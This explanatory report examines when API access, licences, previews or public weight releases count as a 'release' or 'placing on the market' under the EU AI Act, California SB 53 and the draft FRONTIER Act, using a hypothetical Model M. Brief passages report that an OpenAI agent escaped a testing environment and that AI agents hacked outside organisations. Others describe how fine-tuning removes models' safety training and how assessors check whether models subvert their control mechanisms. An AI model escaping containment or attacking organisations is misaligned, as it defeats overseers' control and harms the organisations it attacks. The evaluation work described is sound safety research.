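# When giving access to an AI model through a licence or an API counts as a release

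## How an AI model reaches users, and what a release rule has to define

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a very large set of numbers together with the software that runs them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, seldom sell them. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers send requests to models that stay in data centres, while Meta and DeepSeek have put models on the internet for anyone to download. There are many arrangements between these two, such as tests by outside experts, previews for selected companies, resale through cloud providers, and private copies under licence. In the broad sense, a developer releases a model whenever it lets someone outside the company use or hold it.

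That breadth mattered little until lawmakers began to attach legal duties to the word. Some rules and bills now require a developer to publish a safety report before release, notify an agency, or let a government test the model. The developer then has to know which customer's access triggers the duty, and on which day. Whether a free preview for a dozen companies counts depends on how the drafters defined release.

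### Weights and API access

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what output it gives for an input. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, study it, alter it and pass it on without asking the developer. The developer can't recall the weights once the public has downloaded them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with contributors from more than 30 countries, but copies on private disks and other sites remain.

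With an application programming interface (API), the customer's software sends a request over the internet to a computer that runs the model, and that computer returns the output without sending the weights. A chat application works in much the same way but adds a user interface. The company that hosts the model can monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the company loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties, taken from Kapoor and colleagues, that distinguish downloadable models. Users get broader access, more freedom to customise and the ability to run and adapt the model locally, and the developer can neither withdraw access nor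 monitor use.

Offering a model through an API gives the provider much more control than releasing its weights, but not complete control. Some APIs let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's safety training this way. A provider can at least detect such an attempt and close the account. Lermen and colleagues had the weights of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B and undid its safety training for less than $200 of computing, and nobody was in a position to stop them.

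### Sale, licence and service

The law also distinguishes between sales, licences and services, and these categories don't match the technical ones. A sale transfers ownership, so the buyer of a car may drive it, repaint it or resell it. Under a licence, the owner keeps the property and lets someone else use it on stated terms, as a car rental company does. In a service, the provider keeps the equipment and the customer gets the result of some work, as with a taxi ride. API access is mostly a service, although the contract usually also includes a licence covering what the customer may do with the interface and the outputs.

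A licence can give a customer a complete working copy of a model's weights without transferring ownership. A company that says "we license our model" may therefore have distributed complete copies or none at all. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026), a developer's account of its own model family, describes both arrangements. Anyone can obtain the weights of the smallest model. The two larger models are available through a managed API or under licence, and in selected cases an organisation that passes a review of its security and policies can run a licensed copy on its own machines.

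Unlike a technical control, a licence also needs somebody to enforce it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for military purposes that the licence expressly prohibited, and concludes that legal terms give little practical security once the weights are public.

### One model in eight steps

Suppose a developer builds a model, Model M, and widens access to it as follows.

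| Step | What happens | Where the weights are | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Staff use it | Developer's computers | None needed |
| (b) | Outside evaluators test it | Developer's computers | Testing agreement |
| (c) | Twelve named companies use it free through an API | Developer's computers | Service, unpaid |
| (d) | Any business can pay for the API | Developer's computers | Service, paid |
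| (e) | A cloud company hosts a copy and resells access | Cloud company's computers | Licence to the cloud company, service to its customers |
| (f) | A bank runs a licensed copy on its own servers | Bank's computers | Licence |
| (g) | A rival takes a licence to the weights and hires the team | Rival's computers | Licence, plus employment contracts |
| (h) | Anyone can download it | Anywhere | Public licence |

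The developer owns Model M in every row, so a rule that applied only on a "sale" of the model, in the ordinary sense, would never apply unless the law treated some licences as sales, as several bodies of law do.

Access widens down the table, but the number of users and their control over the model do not always increase together. Steps (c) and (d) use the same computers, weights and interface, and differ only in the customer list and the price. Between (d) and (f), the audience shrinks from any business to one bank, but the bank gets a copy it can run where the developer cannot see it, which no API customer has. Step (e) is the least clear-cut because the cloud company holds a copy but its customers do not, and the contract determines whether the cloud company may do anything with the weights besides serving them.

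### The scale of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) is the usual reference for the idea that release comes in degrees. It replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. At the hosted level, a user can do little more than type into the developer's own interface. An API allows more research and lets outside software call the model. A downloadable model comes without some of its components, typically the training data.

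Solaiman treated the choice of audience as separate from the type of access. A developer can gate hosted, API or downloadable access, which limits it to certain groups, or open it to the public. This fits Model M well, since (c) and (d) are at the same level and differ only in the gate, and the bank at (f) has gated access to a download. She also doubted that gates on downloads work, because researchers share files within their circles. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with a hosted version, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

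Staged release, one of the levels on the scale, describes the timing of a release rather than the channel. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, and each size still had to go out through some channel. The table of access levels in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which derives from later work by Bommasani, drops staged release. Its seven levels separate an API that only answers requests from one that allows fine-tuning, and models released with data and code but with restrictions on use from models released with no restrictions at all. For readers new to the subject, the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compared the levels to ordinary software. It likened a fully closed model to a hedge fund's private trading algorithm, and API access to the cloud interface behind a website builder such as Squarespace. Neither version of the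 table has an obvious row for a private licence to the weights. This is a real omission for anyone drafting a rule, because it leaves steps (f) and (g) of Model M without a clear place in the table.

Later work has mostly refined the scale rather than replaced it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued that the scale measures availability, but that benefits and harms depend on access, meaning whether people have the money, skill and infrastructure to use what is available. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone may download but which takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors to run locally. The processors cost about $200,000, not counting the servers. A small company can instead buy the same model's output by the token from a hosting firm. A model that anyone can download, at step (h), may therefore reach fewer users than one offered through a cheap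 API, at step (d). This is a good reason to consider access as well as release when estimating risk. Access is less useful for writing a trigger, because a developer knows what it has offered and to whom, but can hardly know who owns the hardware.

Toh and Jain depart further from Solaiman's scale by sorting people and purposes instead of channels. Their learning tier is open even to anonymous users. The exploration tier requires registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. The frontier tier is only for vetted organisations, with no public weights. Regulators or national AI safety institutes would run the tiers, whereas Solaiman's scale describes choices that developers make for themselves. The scheme is only a proposal, and it would need an agency able to judge capability, autonomy and intended use before anyone gets access.

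### Writing the channels into law

A statute can list channels by name. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, does this in a model federal bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). The bill uses the term "distribution mode" for the manner in which a developer provides a model and names four: open-weights release, open-source release, on-device distribution, and "hosted inference (serving a model via API or user interface)". Inference is the running of a trained model. A drafter who wants API access to count can name it in the same way, so that courts don't have to decide whether a service is a kind of distribution. The bank's private copy doesn't fit neatly into any of the four modes, but the list begins with "including", so the definition could still cover it.

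Ball's draft uses the list of distribution modes to help decide liability. Under the draft, a court hearing a common-law claim for harm should consider the distribution mode and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in the setting where the harm arose. No mode creates a presumption for or against the developer. The disclosure duties depend on other facts. A developer with 25 million monthly users whose products minors may foreseeably use must publish a specification of how its models should behave, and a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI research and development in 36 months must publish its safety framework.

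### Trigger, duty, deadline, exemption

A rule that attaches consequences to a release needs a trigger (the event that makes a duty apply), the duty itself, a deadline and usually an exemption. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has all four. It is only a bill, and in mid-September it was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

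Under the bill, a developer that deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a report on its website before or at the same time as the deployment. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Deploying means making the model available in commerce to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It does not include giving a third party access for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the model. The report must cover, among other things, the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and the results of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk.

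A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations, for reasons of security or national security, may delay publishing its report until the first deployment without such obligations. To do so, it must send the report to the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security by the original deadline.

The twelve companies at step (c) of Model M presumably use it for their own work and also report its faults to the developer, so whether their access counts as a release under the U.S. House of Representatives bill depends on which purpose is "primary". The definition of a substantial modification covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new fine-tuning option or the release of weights, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A model that has been on sale through an API for a year can therefore trigger the duty again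 even if its weights have not changed. The exact date the duty applies matters to developers because penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and each day is a separate violation.

### Disclosure and review

The report in the FRONTIER Act is a form of disclosure. The developer must publish it, but may then release the model whatever readers think of the contents. A review rule requires someone else to look at the model first. Confidential reporting falls between the two. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes this in the form of a national register, where developers would enter a model's size, training computation, evaluation results and other details before public deployment. They would not need a licence or have to meet a mandatory standard. The government would learn of the model in advance, but the register alone would give it no power to hold the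 model back.

The trigger matters more for review than for publication. Publication can happen on the day of release, but a reviewer needs the model for some time before anyone else has it, so the developer must recognise a release while it is still only a plan. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary process that gives the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts pre-release security review in principle but argues for published thresholds and fixed timelines, so that a company can work out in advance whether the process applies to it. She cites export control as a precedent, since governments have long published figures such as the key length of encryption while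 keeping their methods of assessment secret. Mistakes are also more serious at the far end of the scale, because the host can still switch off an API model if the review comes late, but nobody can switch off a model after step (h).

### Four tests for the trigger

The triggers now in force or under discussion use different tests. Under an outside-access test, the duty arises once someone outside the company can use the model, which for Model M means step (c) at the latest. Under a transfer test, it arises only when the developer gives someone else a copy of the weights, which could exclude the API access at (c) and (d). An audience test depends on how many people get access and who they are, so access for a dozen chosen partners may not trigger the duty even if access for the paying public does.

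The fourth approach has no release trigger. The duty follows from training a model, using it internally or spending enough on research, so it may apply to Model M at step (a) or earlier. The spending threshold in Ball's draft works this way, and he explained why in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Safe Superintelligence, Inc. is spending large sums on research and intends to offer the public no product until it reaches "superintelligence". Ball thinks the public should know how such a company handles the risks in the meantime, but a rule triggered by release would impose no duty on it during that period.

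## European law: offering a model through an API places it on the market

The outside-access test is already law in the European Union. Under the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), a developer takes on duties for a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, when it first supplies the model in the Union in the course of business. This trigger comes from the Union's rules on goods such as toys and machinery.

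The rule covers API access because it is meant to protect the people who use a product or are affected by it. Their exposure is the same whether the supplier calls the contract a sale, a licence or a subscription. A rule that applied only to transfers of ownership would also be easy to avoid, because a developer could rent out what it would otherwise have sold. Recital 106 of the final text, as published by the Council of the EU, adds that a provider should not gain a competitive advantage in Europe by training its models elsewhere under looser copyright standards than the Union's.

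### Supply, paid or free

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online copy of the Act, defines the trigger, "placing on the market", as the first "making available" of a model on the Union market. "Making available" means supplying a model "for distribution or use" on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.

The words "or use" matter most for APIs. When a company sends requests to Model M at step (d), the developer is supplying the model for use, even though the company receives no copy that it could distribute.

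The definition requires a commercial activity but not payment, so a developer that offers a free chatbot to attract paying customers still meets that requirement. Article 3 does not define "commercial activity", so the position of a university that puts a model online is less certain. Recital 109 would, however, exempt people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes.

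Charging for a model can still add to its developer's duties. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence need not keep technical documentation for regulators, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the Union. They lose this exemption if they charge for the model, and it never covers models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. If Model M is above that figure, its developer has the full set of duties at step (h), even though anyone can download the model for free.

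### Recital 97 and a developer's own use

Recital 97 lists libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to place a general-purpose model on the market. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not create duties by itself. The recital and the definition agree on APIs, so the point is about as settled as it can be without a court ruling.

Step (a) of Model M, where only the developer's staff use it, is harder to classify. Under the recital, the duties do not apply if the developer uses its model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and the use does not affect the rights of natural persons. This exemption would probably cover a developer that has Model M summarise minutes of staff meetings, but it would not cover one that has the model screen job applicants, because screening affects the applicants'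 rights.

The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, interprets this as excluding such models from the own-use exception. But the definition of "making available" requires supply, and a developer that keeps a model to itself has supplied it to nobody. For a frontier model that only helps its developer's researchers, the main textual basis for any duty is the word "always" in a recital, and a court might not find that enough.

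Recital 97 distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model with further components such as a user interface. For systems, the Act has a separate trigger, "putting into service", which includes supply "for own use in the Union". Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act can therefore apply to internal deployment, though it acknowledges some uncertainties. The argument is stronger for systems than for models, because "putting into service" does not cover models.

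### The Commission's examples

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight are ways of supplying a model to users: a software library, an API, a public repository, a physical copy, a cloud computing service, a copy on a customer's own infrastructure, a chatbot on a website and a mobile application. The ninth is a developer's internal use of its model, if what it offers outside customers depends on that use or if the use affects people's rights in the Union.

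Four steps of Model M are on this list almost word for word: the paid API at (d), the cloud company's service at (e), the bank's private copy at (f) and the public download at (h). The list clearly covers the bank's copy, which has no clear place in the usual scales of release. Only the earliest of these steps places the model on the market, because the definition refers to the first making available, and the later steps continue that supply.

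The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also wants each example assessed case by case. But it has committed to enforcing the Act according to the guidelines' interpretation, so a developer that departs from that interpretation should expect a challenge from the Commission.

The duties fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. If a company commissions a model from a contractor and then markets it, the company is the provider, not the contractor. A business that builds another developer's model into a product may become the provider of an AI system and take on the duties that apply to that system, but the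 developer remains responsible for the model.

### Customers who modify the model

A customer that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Suppose that training Model M took 6 × 10^25 operations. The bank at step (f) would become a provider only if it used more than a third of that, or 2 × 10^25 operations, on its own version. If the developer kept the training figure secret and the bank could not estimate it, the bank's limit would instead be a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is one-sixth as high.

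A bank that did cross the threshold would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. The justification is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, also uses control and foreseeability, among other principles, to divide duties between providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers.

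The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third of the computation used to train the original model. Computation is also a poor measure of some dangerous changes. Removing a model's safety training, as in the Llama 2-Chat experiment, takes only a tiny fraction of the original amount. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a modification as significant, but a customer reading the guidelines would not expect it to.

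When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it is also unclear who modified the model, because the customer supplies the examples but the developer's computers change the weights. The Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that approach, a bank that fine-tunes its own copy is more likely to count as a modifier than an API customer that uploads the same data.

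### What must be ready on the day

By the time it places a model on the market, a provider must have technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A provider outside the Union must already have appointed a representative there. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Their duty to notify the Commission depends on training computation and can apply before any release.

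Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk. A company that signs up to the chapter must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places such a model on the market. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, the report describes the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and reduced systemic risks.

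A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the signatory's reasons for judging the risks acceptable. The signatory must send in an updated report within five business days of completing the update. For its most capable models on the market, it must provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

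The report is confidential, and the AI Office does not have to approve it before the launch. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must complete the Code's risk-management process before they release a new model of this kind on the EU market, and again before a significant update. A developer that gets the date of placing on the market wrong may therefore start its evaluations too late.

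### A preview for twelve companies

None of the Commission's examples describes step (c), the free preview for twelve named companies. But the Act's wording fairly clearly suggests that the preview places the model on the market if even one of the twelve gets access in the Union. The definition includes free supply, sets no minimum number of customers, and doesn't require that the public be able to sign up. The Commission's example of a copy on "a customer's own infrastructure" needs only one customer, and it would be odd if one private copy counted but an API for twelve companies did not.

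The developer's best reply is that the preview is a test. *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article on what the Act covers, includes two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so it is unlikely to cover a model being prepared for commercial launch. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions".

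Outside evaluators at step (b) probably fall within Article 2(8), since they examine the model for the developer and do not use it in their own business. The twelve companies use it for real work, so their use is not laboratory testing, even though they also report faults. The Act defines conditions under which a real-world test of an AI system is not a placing on the market, but the definition does not mention general-purpose models, so a developer could rely on it for Model M only by analogy.

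If this inference is right, the Model Report is due when the preview begins. The public launch some months later would not be a second placing on the market, and the developer may only have to update the report to reflect wider access. This is in some tension with the Code, which, as ALLAI notes, recognises staged access as a way to reduce risk. A developer may start with a few trusted companies to find out what the risks are, but it would have to submit its risk assessment before learning anything from them.

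A developer that wants to run a preview without the paperwork the Act requires can limit access to twelve companies outside the Union. But one of them may be a multinational whose Paris staff log in to the same account. The Act refers to supply for use "on the Union market", and neither its definitions nor the Commission's examples settle whether incidental use by a foreign customer's European office counts.

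### Launching without Europe

Article 2(1) covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the market in the Union, wherever they are established. A developer can therefore stay outside the model rules by not supplying the model there. A simple example is a developer that refuses European customers access to its API.

The case is harder when a customer outside the Union builds the model into a product and then sells the product in Europe. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the Union market with the product. The original developer is the provider unless it has excluded distribution and use of the model in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion must cover products that others intend to sell there. If it has done so, the company that brings the product to Europe becomes the provider of the model. That company would then have to document how the model was trained,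 possibly without the developer's help.

The European Commission does not specify what form the exclusion has to take. A contract term that forbids use in Europe, including use inside other products, seems sufficient. Blocking European internet addresses may not be, because an American software company could still access the model from the United States and never learn that it was not supposed to sell products built on it in Europe.

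Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act also covers some AI systems outside Europe if their output is used in the Union. The article refers to providers and deployers of systems, not of models. If a consultancy in New York used Model M to write a report for a client in Paris, the consultancy's system might come under the Act, but on the wording of the article, nobody would have placed Model M itself on the Union market.

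### A product that changes every week

A hosted model may get new safeguards one week, new tools the next and further training a month later, all behind the same API, whereas a toy is finished when it leaves the factory. A trigger designed for goods could therefore work badly for hosted models. If every change made a new product, the developer would have to produce new documents every week, but if no change did, the documents would soon be out of date.

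The European Commission deals with this by defining a model broadly. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, the initial training that gives the model its general abilities. It treats any later development by the provider, before or after launch, as part of the same model, so a weekly update is not a new placing on the market. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously, doing so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions.

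According to Samwald and colleagues, if a signatory to the Code deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new version of the Model Report, it must finish the report and the risk assessment behind it before it offers the changed model. This has much the same effect as the FRONTIER Act's rule on substantial modifications, but does not treat the changed model as a second release.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about weekly changes, but it makes a version's placing date depend on whether it counts as the same model as the original. Further training can improve a model considerably without a new pre-training run, so a version on sale two years after launch could be far more capable and still have the original's placing date. The Commission says that the boundary between models is difficult to draw because of techniques such as merging weights and distillation, in which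 one model learns from another's outputs.

A developer could gain time by presenting a new release as a later version of an old model. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this extension to such a model throughout its lifecycle. Whether further training produces a new model also depends on who does it. If Model M's own team trains it further, it stays the same model however much computation the training uses, but if the rival at step (g) hires that team to carry on with the same work, the one-third test for modifications by another company applies.

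### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments to the Act this summer postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), but did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models.

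Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can use its power to evaluate models before release. But under the definitions, a developer becomes a "provider" by placing a model on the market, so a developer that has not yet placed any model on the market could dispute whether it must give the Commission access.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after launch. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data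 or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests to them came after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. OpenAI's agent had escaped from a testing environment. Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market, so whether the Act applies to OpenAI's case could depend on whether the company had already placed the model on the market and whether an attack on a real company still counts as testing. Neither the Commission nor the press has reported a decision on that point, or on whether a partner preview counts as placing a model on the market.

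## American state law: "deploying" means making a model available to a third party

California's test also depends on whether anyone outside the developer gets access to the model, though its wording does not come from the law on goods. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report by the time it "deploys" a model. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will offer them in those states as well as everywhere else.

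The laws apply only to frontier models, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, the same as in the federal FRONTIER Act and ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Only a handful of models exceed it today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. With the 6 × 10^25 operations assumed above, Model M would be subject to the full European duties but to none of these state laws. Suppose instead that its training took 2 × 10^26 operations and that its developer earns more than $500 million a year. The developer would then be a "large frontier developer" with additional duties.

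### What counts as deploying

Under SB 53, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Any one of these purposes is enough, so the definition covers API access at step (d), which makes the model available for use, even though it doesn't mention APIs. A company that builds the model into a product also combines it with other software.

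SB 53 does not define "third party". The ordinary meaning is anyone other than the developer, which excludes the staff at step (a) but includes the evaluators at step (b) and the twelve companies at step (c). The act also does not say whether an "affiliate" is a third party. It defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or has the same controller, and uses the term in setting the revenue threshold. If Model M's developer let a sister company build a search engine on the model, the developer could argue that it had not yet deployed Model M.

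As in Europe, giving a single customer free access is enough to make a model "available". The wording also suggests that the duty arises when the developer opens access, so a developer that switches on accounts on Monday has probably deployed the model that day, even if nobody logs in until Thursday.

But the third party must get the model for one of the listed activities. Many developers keep their weights on computers rented from a cloud company, which therefore holds a copy. This is probably not deployment if the company has no right to run the model for itself or its customers. At step (e), the company does have that right.

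The definition does not require the third party to be in any particular place. Crowell & Moring read the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer. A preview for twelve companies, all in Texas, would test this reading, because the developer would have deployed the model under the definition without giving anyone in California access to it.

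### The report due by deployment

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new model. The report must include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

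A developer can put all of this in the system card or model card that it already publishes with a model. The act doesn't require a waiting period or approval of the report, so a developer may publish it and open the API at the same time. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments to the bill limited the safety frameworks to large developers and left those earning less than $500 million with a less stringent report.

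The act does not define the "release date" that the report must contain. In a staged launch, a developer might enter the date of the public launch, even though its duty to publish arose when the preview began.

### New models and modified models

The developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. SB 53 does not define this phrase either, but it requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company determines that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each large developer therefore writes its own test, which it must follow because the act requires it to comply with its framework. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report on modified models but needs no framework, so it may have no written test. DLA Piper (2025) points out a similar gap in the rule on changes to the framework itself,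 since the act does not define "material modification".

The phrase seems to refer to changes in the model, not in its audience. Suppose Model M's developer publishes its report at the start of the preview, opens the API to paying customers three months later, and puts the same weights online the following year. The model is no longer new at step (d), and nobody has modified it, so the developer probably owes no second report then, or even at step (h). The federal FRONTIER Act would deal with this case better, because its definition of a substantial modification can include the release of weights. In California, a developer may write such a rule into its framework, but the act does not clearly require one.

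SB 1047, a stricter Californian predecessor of SB 53, passed the legislature in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. In the version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created another covered model. The bill also had a separate term, "post-training modification", for changing a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning.

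The wording makes a large difference to the bank at step (f). Under that version of SB 1047, the bank's version would have become a covered model in its own right once the bank had used computation equal to 15% of that used in the original training. The European guidelines set the threshold for becoming a provider at a third, or about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold for a frontier model. On the most natural reading, the bank would have to use more than 10^26 operations of its own, which is half the original amount.

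SB 53 is more flexible about changes that the original developer makes. For example, removing safety training could count as a substantial modification, though a numerical test would miss it.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

A developer does not deploy a model if it gives a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This exception matters because the transparency report has to describe the part that outside evaluators played, so they need access before the report is due. The exception also matches how developers already spoke of testing. OpenAI, for example, has described the independent evaluations it has supported since GPT-4, on early versions of its models, as taking place "prior to deployment".

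OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four are third parties, even when their staff work in OpenAI's offices. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will have access to selected models, including some unreleased ones. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. This work is clearly evaluation, as are METR's two assessments of alignment and monitoring, which focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

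The work of the other two assessors is less typical. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Strictly speaking, Transluce is evaluating the tests, but it does so to learn how well they capture behaviour such as deception in the models. If its staff only read test results, OpenAI has not made a model available to them at all. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help debug them, and ITPro reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. This work resembles engineering help more than an outside check, but the exception also covers developing a model.

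Under SB 53, the agreements therefore don't oblige OpenAI to publish a transparency report on the unreleased models. If OpenAI later deploys one, the report will have to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. Otherwise, the public will depend on what the assessors publish. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be left out, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

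Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI limits what the assessors can see and, in Apollo Research's case, chooses which employees they may speak to. These limits are a good reason to be cautious about the assessors' findings, but they don't affect the exception, which depends on the purpose of the access. An evaluator doesn't have to be independent or have full access, so a developer could pay a friendly consultant to do the work.

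The word "primary" allows for some other use. Mother Jones reports that researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. An assessor that used an unreleased model to run such agents would be using the model as a tool, but its access would still be mainly for evaluation.

### A customer preview that collects feedback

The twelve companies at step (c) report Model M's faults to the developer, but feedback alone can't qualify their access for the exception. Developers also learn from paying customers' complaints and usage, so if feedback were enough to make access "evaluation", an ordinary commercial API could fall outside the act.

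The exception's wording ties the purpose to the act of making the model available, which suggests that the developer's purpose counts more than the customer's. A court would still have to infer that purpose from the facts. A preview looks like a test if the developer sets the tasks, requires written results, forbids use in live products and closes the accounts at the end. It looks like early commercial access if the companies choose their own tasks, put the outputs into their products and keep their accounts until the public launch. On the facts given for step (c), the companies get a working tool and the developer gets some bug reports. This is probably a deployment, so the report is due when the first company gets access.

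The test applies to access for "a third party", so the developer may have to classify each of the twelve companies separately. Giving access to eleven security firms that only probe the model for weaknesses would not trigger the duty, but giving it to a twelfth company that used the model to write code for its customers would.

SB 53 does not say that an evaluation must concern safety, so "evaluating" could also have its ordinary meaning of trying a product to decide whether to buy it. If a bank has a free trial of Model M for that purpose, the exception, read literally, covers the trial, at least while the bank does no real work with the model. This reading fits poorly with a law about catastrophic risk, because the bank is not looking for dangers that the developer could then report.

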